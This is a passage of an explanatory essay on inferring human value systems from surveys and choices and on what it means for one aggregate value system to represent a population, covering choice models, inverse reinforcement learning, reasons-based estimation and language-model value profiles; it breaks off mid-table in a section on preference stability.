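# Can One Value System Represent a Population? Inferring and Aggregating Values from Preference Data

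## What would it mean for one value system to represent a population?

Governments, economists and survey researchers have long tried to infer what a population values from what its members say and do. Value surveys ask people how important religion is in their lives. Transport economists study how much drivers would pay for a more reliable journey. More recently, computer scientists have joined in because they want AI systems to act on human values. Some of this work produces a single ranking of values, or a single set of numbers, which its makers present as the population's own.

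Whether one such set can represent millions of people depends a good deal on what "represent" means. The word has several meanings that are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

### Values, preferences and choices

A value is something a person holds to be important, such as safety or tradition, and uses to judge options. Values are general, so someone who cares about safety brings that concern to choosing a car, a school and a government. A preference is narrower and ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a particular agent and always compares one thing with another. "Safety matters to me" expresses a value, and "I'd rather take the train than drive" expresses a preference. Someone could prefer the train because it is safer, saves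 money or leaves time to read, so a preference alone is weak evidence of the value behind it.

Economists distinguish two kinds of evidence about preferences. Stated preference data record what people say they would do in a hypothetical but realistic situation, and revealed preference data record what they chose in a real market. In *Econometrics of Stated Preferences*, Fiebig and Yoo describe a survey in which nursing students and recent graduates chose among three hypothetical jobs that differed in salary, type of hospital and other features. A survey of working nurses would yield revealed preference data, but it would typically record the job each nurse took and not the ones she turned down, which makes it hard to tell why she chose it. Fiebig and Yoo also stress that both terms refer to data from which researchers can infer preferences, not to the preferences themselves.

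Some economists would reject that last point. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, but behaviourists, who think preferences only describe patterns of choice, still disagree with mentalists, who think they are states of mind. Anyone who wants to infer values more or less has to side with the mentalists, because a value is supposed to be part of the reason for a choice.

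### What a value system contains

A list of someone's values does not settle what they will prefer. Many people associate security with gun control, as Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, point out, while others associate it with being able to defend themselves with a gun. Both camps value security. They differ in their grounding, which is an account of how far each option serves each value. (Other names for roughly the same thing are "interpretation", "judgement" and "decision matrix".)

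People also differ in how much each value counts for them. Researchers usually express this as value weights, numbers that sum to one. A value system is a grounding together with value weights, or with a plain ranking of the values, and it yields a ranking of the options. The commonest recipe is the linear score, which Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, chose because it is simple and easy to interpret:

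score of an option = (weight of value 1 × how far the option serves value 1) + (weight of value 2 × how far it serves value 2) + …

The option with the highest total score ranks first. Adding up scores this way is a substantial assumption, because it requires, for instance, that the value of a little more safety does not depend on how much comfort the option already offers.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of friends who must choose between a private car and car sharing. They judge by three values: power (here, control over when and where one travels), tradition and safety. Each friend rates how well each option serves each value, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). One friend, whom we can call Tom, gives car sharing a 2 for power because he can't leave whenever he likes, a 5 for tradition because he is used to carpooling,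 and a 5 for safety because he thinks he drives badly. Ruth and Inga, below, are variations on Tom. Ruth has the same weights as Tom and disagrees with him only about which option is safer. Inga has the same grounding as Tom but different weights.

| | Weights (power, tradition, safety) | Marks for private car | Marks for car sharing | Car score | Sharing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6, 3, 5 | 2, 5, 3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
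| Tom | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Inga | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

For example, Tom's score for the car is 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.6. He prefers to share. Ruth has exactly the same priorities as Tom but prefers the car. Inga also prefers the car. She agrees with Tom about what the two options offer, but control matters more to her than safety. Ruth and Inga have identical scores. Someone who watched the three of them travel would group Ruth with Inga and would not learn that Ruth shares Tom's priorities.

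The line between the two kinds of disagreement depends partly on how one draws up the list of values. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest splitting "security" into "personal security" and "public security". Supporters and opponents of gun control could then agree on which policy serves which value and disagree about the weights instead. Tom and Ruth, however, may already mean the same thing by safety, and his low mark for the car may simply reflect how he drives. A grounding mixes what a word means to someone with what that person believes about the world, and the numbers don't separate the two.

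### From many people's data to one value system

In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) set out the scheme that most of the recent technical work follows. They call the process value inference and divide it into three steps. Identification finds which values are relevant to a decision. Estimation works out each person's value system from surveys, choices or the reasons people give. Aggregation combines the individual value systems into an aggregate value system, a single system offered as the population's own.

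The first step is to identify the relevant values, because general lists of human values are too broad for most practical questions and priorities shift with context. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. This step uses both what people do and how they justify it, since an action alone often fits several values, as with Ruth and Inga.

A mistake at any step affects the final result. Liscio and colleagues imagine that a citizen called Amber takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules, and that her estimated value system differs noticeably from society's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the method may have misread her behaviour, or Amber may dispute the supposed gap, in which case the aggregation needs to be checked. It is also possible that the method got everything right and she really does differ from most people.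 The final numbers look much the same in all these cases, so Liscio and colleagues want software to go back and ask Amber.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) observe that the scheme does not cover learning the grounding, which means inferring from people's judgements how well each option serves each value. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues read the estimation step more broadly, as covering interpretations as well as priorities. The difference matters because a survey of priorities alone would give Ruth and Tom the same value system and be wrong about one of them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues handle the problem by assuming that people in one society nearly agree on what each value means, but this assumption needs its own defence.

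### Four things "represent" can mean

The word "representative" had several meanings long before anyone applied it to value systems. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) found it used for what is typical, for a proportionate match between a sample and a population, and, more loosely, for accuracy or inclusiveness. An aggregate value system might represent people by summarising their data, predicting their choices, guiding a decision that binds them all, or speaking with their authority, and doing one of these does not ensure that it does the others.

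Summary is the least demanding sense of representation. The average of the three friends' value systems puts weights of about 0.33 on power, 0.20 on tradition and 0.47 on safety, and rates the car 3.7 for safety and sharing 4.3. These figures are correct as averages. Read as one person's view, though, they mean that safety matters most and sharing is safer, yet the car is the better choice overall (by 4.3 to 3.7), which none of the three friends thinks. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single consensus "might not be representative of any individual". Large surveys show something similar. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that individuals differ substantially in their value priorities, while the averages of most societal groups fall in a similar order. That order is a real finding about groups, but it could still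 describe a particular person poorly.

Prediction has a standard measure, and in this literature the measure has taken over the name representativeness. It is the average share of people's stated or observed preferences that their assigned value system reproduces. For each person, count the comparisons on which the value system ranks the two options differently from the way the person did, and divide by the number of comparisons that person made. Call the result d. With n people,

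representativeness = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

A score of 1 means the value system reproduces every preference, and 0 means it reproduces none. On the three friends' one question, the average value system picks the car, which matches Ruth's and Inga's preferences, so it scores two thirds. No single value system can score higher, because it has to pick one option and the friends are split two to one.

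However, the baseline for this score should be higher than zero. On a choice between two options, a coin toss agrees with each person about half the time, so it scores about one half whatever the population is like, or slightly less if some people report indifference, since a coin can't predict "equal". Where most people want the same thing, a rule that always picks the popular option will beat the coin, even though it contains no information about values. Among the friends, it scores two thirds. And because the measure is an average over people, it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A score of 0.8 could mean that the value system is right about everyone four times out of five, or that it is always right about 80% of people and always wrong about the other 20%. Most people would object much more to the second case.

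A value system can also predict people's choices well but summarize their values badly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their 2025 method on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom made nine choices between two routes. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single value system reproduced 80.7% of the average person's choices, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. It put practically all its weight on comfort and none on time or cost. This is hard to believe as a description of what Swiss travellers care about, especially since about 126 of the 388 people landed in groups that put time or cost first when the researchers allowed three value systems. The likely cause is the grounding. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter gap between trains. In the 28% of cases where those two features conflicted,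 the model could score comfort either way. The researchers suspect that it used this freedom to fit the choices, so "comfort" may have come to mean whatever helped to predict them. The same effect appears in the example of the three friends, where a value system with all its weight on power also scores two thirds, though two of the three give power a weight of only 0.2.

A value system that predicts people's separate choices may still be a bad guide to a joint one. Suppose the three friends travel together and Ruth drives. Tom marked the car down for safety because of his own driving, so his mark no longer applies, however well it predicts what he does alone. Following most people's preferences can also be unfair. Abia Alonso and colleagues discuss public money for replacing stairs with ramps, which directly benefits a minority and so tends to draw little support. A value system that faithfully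 reproduced most people's preferences could lead to a decision against the ramps, and they argue that fairness here means giving extra weight to people with restricted mobility. They also note that an aggregate close to everyone's weights can still recommend projects that few people would have picked. They therefore build the aggregate so that both its weights and its decisions stay as close as possible to those of the individuals.

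Authority is the hardest of the four to get from data. The standard treatment in political theory is Hanna Pitkin's, from 1967, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. Pitkin distinguishes resemblance (the representative is like the represented), acting in people's interest, the symbolic meaning a representative has for them, and the formal arrangements by which they authorise a representative and can later punish or remove one. Her list doesn't include prediction. Elected politicians often have authority without resembling the people they represent, whereas an aggregate value system is more likely to resemble people without having authority from them. Liscio and colleagues accept as much when they say that value inference is legitimate only if the people concerned consent to it and have explicit channels for disputing the results.

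In practice, people blur these senses, usually by treating a summary of a population as if it had the authority to speak for that population. Chasalow and Levy describe how George Gallup advertised his opinion polls in the 1930s and 40s as a miniature electorate that would restore the voice of the common man, while the polls under-sampled African Americans, immigrants, women and people with lower incomes. The current proposals have a milder version of the same problem. In the 2023 round of Paris's participatory budget, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, 137,622 people voted, or about 6.5% of residents. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that an aggregate of all citizens' values could offset the bias from low turnout. This might well produce a fairer budget, but the other 93.5% would influence the result without having asked to, and quite possibly without knowing about it.

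Better sampling doesn't remove the problem, and it can make it worse. For decades the US Department of Agriculture estimated harvests from the reports of volunteer farmers. It valued them for their judgement and public spirit, and they were neither typical farmers nor meant to be. When their accuracy came into question in the 1920s, the department turned first to farmers' reports on their own farms and eventually to random sampling. Random selection suited the government's planning needs, but it ended the department's long relationships with volunteers and the part farmers had played in the work. Farmers could still decline to answer the survey, but they could no longer volunteer to take part.

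## How are value systems inferred from surveys and choices?

Researchers can't observe a value system directly, so they infer it from what people say and do. The main methods differ in the evidence they use and in where the grounding comes from. The source of the grounding gets less attention, even though it can change the results a lot.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Source of the grounding |
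|---|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaires | Ratings of values | Each person's priorities | None, because the questions don't mention options |
| Choice models | Choices between described options | How much each feature of an option counts | The researcher, who decides which feature stands for which value |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Records of behaviour over time | A reward function, sometimes with value weights | The researcher, or people's comparisons of options on one value at a time |
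| Choices with reasons | Choices and written explanations | A ranking of values for each person | All participants' explanations, adjusted for each person |
| Value profiles | A person's past ratings | A description of that person's values in words | A language model's reading of the description |

### Asking people directly

Many value surveys rely on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) traces values to three things people everywhere have to manage: their biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival of their group. The original theory arranges ten basic values, including security, tradition, power and benevolence, in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict.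 Schwartz treats the circle as continuous, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful. A later version has 19 values and splits security into personal and societal security, much as Abia Alonso and colleagues proposed for the gun control dispute.

Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate abstract words such as "equality", which works only if they have already put their values into such terms. His Portrait Values Questionnaire instead describes a person ("It is important to her to have a good time") and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. The European Social Survey used a 21-item version for its first eleven rounds, then switched to 20 shorter items in Round 12 (2025–26). *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, whose scores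 are not directly comparable with the old ones. During test interviews in Germany, Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should answer as the person they were before the war or the person they had become, so the researchers added "now" to the instructions.

Researchers need to make one correction to raw answers before comparing people. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 6, one respondent gives security a 6, tradition a 5 and hedonism a 4, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2. The first seems to care about hedonism as much as the second cares about security, but may just give higher ratings in general. Researchers therefore centre the answers by subtracting each person's average across all the items. Both respondents end up with +1, 0 and −1. The German social science institute GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of individuals or groups. Schwartz, quoted by Borg and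 Bardi, argues that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure how important each value is relative to the others. But if the first respondent truly cares more about everything, centring erases that difference.

These scores aren't value weights either. Centred scores average zero and some are negative, so a researcher who wants weights that sum to one has to add a conversion rule that isn't part of the questionnaire. The scores are also rather noisy for individuals. The 21-item version has only two or three questions on each value, and Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.57 on a measure where 1 would mean that the questions about a value agree perfectly. Averages over thousands of people can still be useful with that much noise, but a ranking of one person's ten values is less reliable.

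The World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two long-running programmes of national surveys, don't build on a single theory of this kind. They ask about values, such as how important family, work and religion are to the respondent, and separately about options, such as whether divorce or euthanasia can be justified. Having both in one dataset lets researchers estimate a grounding, which Schwartz's questionnaire alone doesn't allow. For example, they can measure how much religious respondents' judgements of divorce differ from everyone else's.

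### Working back from choices

Someone can rate every value highly on a questionnaire at no cost. Choices force people to give something up, and economists have a standard way of measuring what they give up, the random utility model. It splits the utility of an option (how attractive the option is to a person) into a part that the researcher can calculate, V, and a random part, ε, that covers everything the researcher hasn't measured. For a train journey:

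U = V + ε, where V = (b₁ × minutes) + (b₂ × francs) + (b₃ × changes of train)

The person picks the option with the highest U. The researcher can't see ε and so can only calculate probabilities. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the logit formula, given here as in Apollo's *Model file examples*, part of the documentation for a free program for estimating choice models:

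probability of choosing option i = e^(Vᵢ) / (e^(V₁) + e^(V₂) + …)

Two options with equal V each have a 50% chance of being chosen. As the difference in V grows, the chance of choosing the option with the higher V approaches 100% without reaching it. A computer uses the descriptions of the options and people's choices to search for the coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ that make those choices most probable.

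With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons, where the data record only which of two things someone preferred. It gives each option a strength s and sets the probability that i beats j at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). The two formulas are the same when s = e^V. AI developers fit the model to people's comparisons of two chatbot answers.

Apollo distributes the data from the Swiss train survey in the previous section, and its *LC no covariates output* (2025) reports a model that divides the travellers into two groups. In the first group, each extra minute lowers V by 0.216, each extra franc by 0.793 and each change of train by 2.774. (The model also includes the gap between trains, omitted here.) Dividing one coefficient by another gives the exchange rate between the two attributes. A minute is worth 0.216 / 0.793 = 0.27 francs to this group,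 or about 16 francs an hour, and avoiding a change is worth about 3.50 francs.

The value weights we get from the coefficients depend on the units we measure each feature in. Let time stand for time efficiency, fares for cost efficiency and changes for comfort. If we rescale the three coefficients to sum to one, comfort gets 0.73 and time 0.06. If we measure time in hours instead of minutes, time gets 0.78 and comfort 0.17, although nothing about the travellers has changed. The usual remedy is to fix a range for each feature. Suppose the routes we compare differ by at most 20 minutes, 10 francs and one change, and each route gets a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on each value.

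| Value | Coefficient (without its minus sign) | Largest difference | Product | Value weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 0.216 per minute | 20 minutes | 4.31 | 0.29 |
| Cost efficiency | 0.793 per franc | 10 francs | 7.93 | 0.53 |
| Comfort | 2.774 per change | 1 change | 2.77 | 0.18 |

These weights depend on the range as well as on the people. If fares differed by at most 2 francs, the weight on cost would drop from 0.53 to 0.18, but the exchange rates would stay the same. So a statement like "cost has a weight of 0.53" is incomplete without the range of fares. Asking people in the abstract how much cost matters to them has the same problem.

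The example also depends on using train changes to represent comfort. Because that meaning is fixed in advance, comfort can't absorb the effects of everything else, and time and cost both clearly matter. Comfort did absorb those effects when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let their program learn part of the grounding.

### Letting people differ

The simplest choice model is a pooled model, which has one set of coefficients for everyone. A latent class model assumes that the population contains a few groups, each with its own coefficients. The program estimates the coefficients and the groups' sizes together, without anyone sorting people into groups beforehand.

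The Swiss travellers split into 51% in the first group and 49% in the second. The second group's coefficients imply that an hour is worth about 44 francs and avoiding a change about 12. With the same ranges as before, its value weights are 0.40 for time, 0.27 for cost and 0.33 for comfort. Because the weights are scaled to sum to one, they hide a large difference between the groups. A member of the first group has a 3% chance of taking a route that is 20 minutes faster and 10 francs more expensive, while a member of the second has a 56% chance. The second group's coefficients are all much smaller, so its choices are much harder to predict from the features of the routes. Its members may care less about all three values, or they may have answered carelessly or been considering something else. The choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

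The model also gives an estimate for each individual. Before we know anything about a traveller, the probability that they belong to the second group is 49%. If they take the fast, expensive route once, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence) raises it to 95%. Nine choices usually provide much more information, though they still can't identify coefficients that neither group has.

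Mixed logit drops the groups and lets each coefficient vary continuously across the population. The researcher chooses the shape of the distribution, and the program estimates its centre and spread. Apollo's *MMNL preference space output* (2025) uses a shape that rules out anyone liking higher fares. It estimates that the typical traveller values an hour at about 23 francs and that the middle half of travellers range from 11 to 47. This model fits the Swiss data clearly better than the two-group model, with eight estimated parameters instead of ten, so the two groups are best read as a convenient simplification. Some of that wide range comes from assumptions. The model treats people's sensitivity to time as unrelated to their sensitivity to cost, and nine choices per person provide little information about the extremes.

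A better fit doesn't guarantee better forecasts. *Flexibility without foresight* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) compared mixed logit and latent class models with simpler ones, using theoretical arguments and two case studies, one on real choices and one on survey choices. The more complex models predicted individual choices and market shares no better, except when predicting further choices by people already in the data, for whom the researcher can use individual estimates. These models are therefore useful for describing differences among the people surveyed, but they won't reveal the value system of someone who never took part.

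Hierarchical Bayesian estimation is another way to obtain individual estimates. It treats each person's coefficients as a draw from a population distribution and estimates the people and the population at the same time. A person's estimated coefficients are close to what their own choices suggest if they made many consistent choices, but close to the population average if they made few. As a result, people who gave few answers will look more typical than they are. The output is a range of plausible coefficients for each person, which shows how uncertain the estimates are.

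These estimates also go out of date. The Swiss data come from a 2003 paper. In preliminary results from a new Swiss survey, *SP survey 2025 on mode, route and departure time choices* (Schmid, Ruyssen and colleagues, 2026) finds signs that travellers now value their time more highly than earlier surveys in the series showed.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Choosing between two trains is a single decision, but driving across a city takes many, and a driver may turn into a slow street only because it leads to a motorway. AI researchers analyse such sequences of decisions using inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns points to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most points overall. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with records of what someone did and searches for a reward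 function that would make that behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. The researcher must also supply a model of the surroundings, including which actions were possible and where each would have led. In one popular version, the probability of taking a whole route is proportional to e^(total reward), which is the logit formula applied to routes instead of single choices.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who always picks option a over b and c. Any reward function that puts a on top fits these choices, however it ranks b and c. A reward function alone also doesn't identify the values behind a choice, so the method has two steps. First, experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time, such as sustainability,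 and the program learns a grounding from their answers. It then uses the routes a driver took to infer the weight that driver gives each value.

Their running example shows why the two steps are worth separating. A short trip through a congested centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway trip scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who counts efficiency twice as heavily gets totals of −5.6 and −5.4, and so takes the motorway. Anyone who saw only the choice might conclude that this driver puts sustainability first. The method is more likely to identify the driver's priorities correctly, provided that everyone accepts the same grounding and the driver chooses the best route according to those priorities. So far the evidence comes from simulated firefighters and from simulated drivers on a network based on Shanghai's roads. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave tests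 on real people to future work.

### Using people's reasons

Asking people is an easier way to find out why they made a choice. In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted 1,376 people about its energy policy. Each had 100 points to divide among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving things to residents, and could explain each allocation in writing. Of these participants, 876 wrote a total of 3,229 explanations. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) used the results to test ways of combining choices with reasons, and *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) extended the work. Four annotators marked the values in the explanations, and the study kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness,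 nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

Estimation starts with a rough grounding, the same for everyone, that links a value to an option if at least 20 explanations mention that value in support of that option. The simplest estimate then gives each value all the points that a person assigned to the options linked to it. Cost-effectiveness is linked to all six options, so it receives all 100 points and ranks first, or ties for first, for every participant, regardless of how they assigned their points.

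Siebert and colleagues compare that estimate with four others. They differ in what happens when a person's explanation doesn't fit the ranking that the choices imply:

- **Reasons only:** count how often a person mentions each value and ignore the points, so no conflict can arise.
- **Tie-breaking:** keep the ranking from choices, and use reasons only to separate values that tie.
- **Reasons over choices:** if a person explains an option by a value that ranks below others they didn't mention, cut the links between those other values and that option for this person, then recount the points.
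- **Reasons against reasons:** if a person explains one option by leadership and another by self-determination, and the grounding links both values to both options, keep only the link that the person gave for each option.

A hypothetical resident, Fenna, gives 70 points to leaving things to residents and 30 to large-scale generation in a few places. She explains only the first choice, saying that people should decide for themselves. Based on her choices alone, cost-effectiveness and nature get 100 points each and the other three values get 70. The third rule cuts the links between the top two values and the option she explained, which leaves them with 30 points each. Self-determination now ties with leadership and cooperation on 70, and the tie-breaking rule puts it first. Fenna never mentioned leadership or cooperation either, but they stay above cost-effectiveness because the rule cuts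 links only for values that had outranked the one she named. The rule resolves the conflict between her choices and her explanation by assuming that the shared grounding, which links values to options, was wrong about her.

The case for trusting people's stated reasons comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value shaped a person's choice, it should therefore appear in their explanation. Many psychologists would object that people often choose by intuition and find reasons to justify the choice afterwards. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this view but say they aim to support public participation, where the reasons people are willing to state matter in their own right, rather than to model how individuals make moral decisions.

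To evaluate the variants, two people who were familiar with the consultation read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They judged only pairs on which the variants disagreed, without seeing the estimates. On the pairs where the evaluators agreed, a combination of the three conflict rules matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Reasons alone did almost as well. The fourth rule by itself did slightly worse than choices alone.

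I would not be the only reader to find this test weak.

The two evaluators had read the explanations, which favours methods that use explanations. They agreed on only 122 (45%) of the 269 comparisons they both made. Nobody asked the participants themselves, which Liscio and colleagues say would have been the most effective check. The choice of method matters a good deal, because for the same consultation, leadership comes last in the average ranking when values are inferred from choices alone and first when they are inferred from reasons alone.

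A follow-up experiment tried using a language model instead of human annotators to label the values in participants' explanations. The model did moderately well, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers then simulated asking the participants whose choices conflicted most with their explanations to correct the labels. This improved the estimates no faster than picking participants at random, perhaps because most of the people with the largest conflicts had written very little.

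### Describing values in words

The Dutch study fits people's reasons into a list of five values, while *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes each person's values in free text. A language model takes some of a person's ratings, such as judgements about whether a comment counts as hate speech, and writes a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model uses this value profile to predict how the same person rated other items. If the profile improves the predictions, it must contain something true about how that person judges, though not necessarily their real reasons.

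Sorensen and colleagues measured the improvement by comparing prediction errors with and without information about the rater. On the four larger datasets, which covered US political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgements, the best profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the ratings they summarised. This percentage is a share of the improvement in prediction that comes from knowing a rater's past answers, not a share of the differences between people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error is 1.00 for an unknown rater, 0.90 with the rater's past answers and 0.93 with the profile. The profile keeps 70% of the information because it reduces the error by 0.07 out of a possible 0.10, but most of the error remains.

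Demographic data such as age, sex and education usually helped little, and profiles were more informative in four of the five datasets that included such data. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Larger language models wrote better profiles. The best in the study came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so current models would probably do better.

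Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones. For political opinions and toxic replies, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as giving each person their own. For hate speech and moral judgements, shared profiles predicted much less well than individual ones, either because the method failed to find the right groups or because people's disagreements on those subjects don't sort them into a few groups.

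## What must be assumed before answers and choices reveal values?

The methods described so far all infer what people care about from what they said or did. That inference depends on assumptions about people that researchers often leave unstated. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values and recorded the view of values behind each one. They found that 79% never define values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for them, and 90% treat them as measurable. Utility maximisation, which represents everything a person wants as one score to make as high as possible, appears in 87%, and 91% don't specify any particular group whose values they address.

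The finding that 53% of papers treat values as static is weak, because the two people who read each paper agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treats values as fixed or changing. The finding on whether papers treat values as measurable is firmer, with 89% agreement. The sample is also limited to papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about training AI on people's comparisons, so a heavy reliance on preferences was likely from the start. Still, most of the assumptions in these papers are much older than AI, and economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued about them for decades.

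### Choices express values

Two boys find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy politely tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. The first gets angry, so the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, of course. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the small one.

The economist Amartya Sen tells this story to attack the idea that people's choices show what is good for them. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) uses "commitment" to mean choosing an option that a person expects to leave them worse off than an available alternative. If the first boy had been glad to see his friend enjoy the large apple, he would have had no reason to be angry. If he had chosen first, he would have taken the small apple out of politeness while still wanting the large one. As *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains,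 Sen was attacking the old economic principle that self-interest alone moves people. He thought a choice could be a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare was only one.

This criticism is a bigger problem for economists who infer welfare from choices than for researchers who infer values, because politeness is a value and the boy's choice would have expressed it. But researchers can misread the choice if politeness isn't on their list of values. A researcher whose choice model had size as its only feature would conclude that the boy likes small apples. Sen's evidence that the boy acted out of duty is the boy's anger, which a record of choices wouldn't include.

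In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends economists by arguing that they treat a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes in everything relevant to the choice except the person's beliefs and constraints. Duty then counts as part of a preference, and someone can prefer that one party win an election while knowing that the result won't affect them. This broader definition answers Sen's objection, but it makes values harder to find. A ranking by safety alone is a partial evaluation, and choices reveal only the total one, which combines safety with duty, habit and whim.

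Choices still depend on beliefs and constraints as well as on the total. A commuter who drives because she wrongly thinks there is no train may prefer the train. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing every option in a survey, as the Swiss train survey did, although respondents then give up nothing real when they choose. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), the philosopher Erik Angner replied to Hausman that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference. That may be right if the aim is only to forecast sales, but researchers who want to know people's reasons do need one.

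### The researcher knows how people err

People forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so some of their choices go against their own values. Correcting for these errors requires knowing what form they take. The logit formula, for example, assumes that errors are random and become rarer as the gap in value between two options grows.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask how much an observer could learn without any such assumption. They describe a person in two parts. The reward function R scores the options, and the planner p turns the scores into behaviour, so p contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that results. Suppose Mira always takes the train to work and never drives. Here are two explanations:

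- **p and R:** the train scores 1 and the car 0, and Mira picks the highest score. She takes the train.
- **−p and −R:** the train scores −1 and the car 0, and Mira picks the lowest score. She takes the train.

In the second explanation, Mira would rather drive but makes the wrong choice every morning. Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour every day. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour when given those rewards, even if only by ignoring them. Someone who acted on Mira's behalf without knowing her rewards therefore couldn't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

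Choosing the simplest explanation may not reveal what Mira wants. The second explanation looks contrived, but it is only a pair of minus signs longer than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They prove that, if the programming language is reasonable, some useless explanations are close to the simplest available, such as "Mira wants nothing and just does what she does" or "whatever Mira does is exactly what she wants". A realistic account has to include much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full description of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, though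 a plausible one.

If we assume that Mira knows what she prefers and tells the truth, we can find out by asking her. But her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and without that assumption it could also be explained by her reporting the opposite of what she wants.

Inferring values may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational, and they propose building such assumptions into inference methods. Other researchers have already estimated people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present.

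To infer the values of a whole population, a researcher must still decide whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A researcher who applies one theory of error to everybody takes a side in disagreements like these before combining anyone's values.

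### Preferences exist before anyone asks

A survey can reveal a preference only if the person already has one. Slovic and other psychologists have argued that people often construct their preferences when asked, and that the form of the question affects the result. Their best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had already preferred one of the bets, they should have both chosen it and priced it higher. The experiment with social security numbers also supports this view.

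A more basic check is to ask the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled so that people would be less likely to notice. The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. One of its difficult pairs looked like this:

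| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
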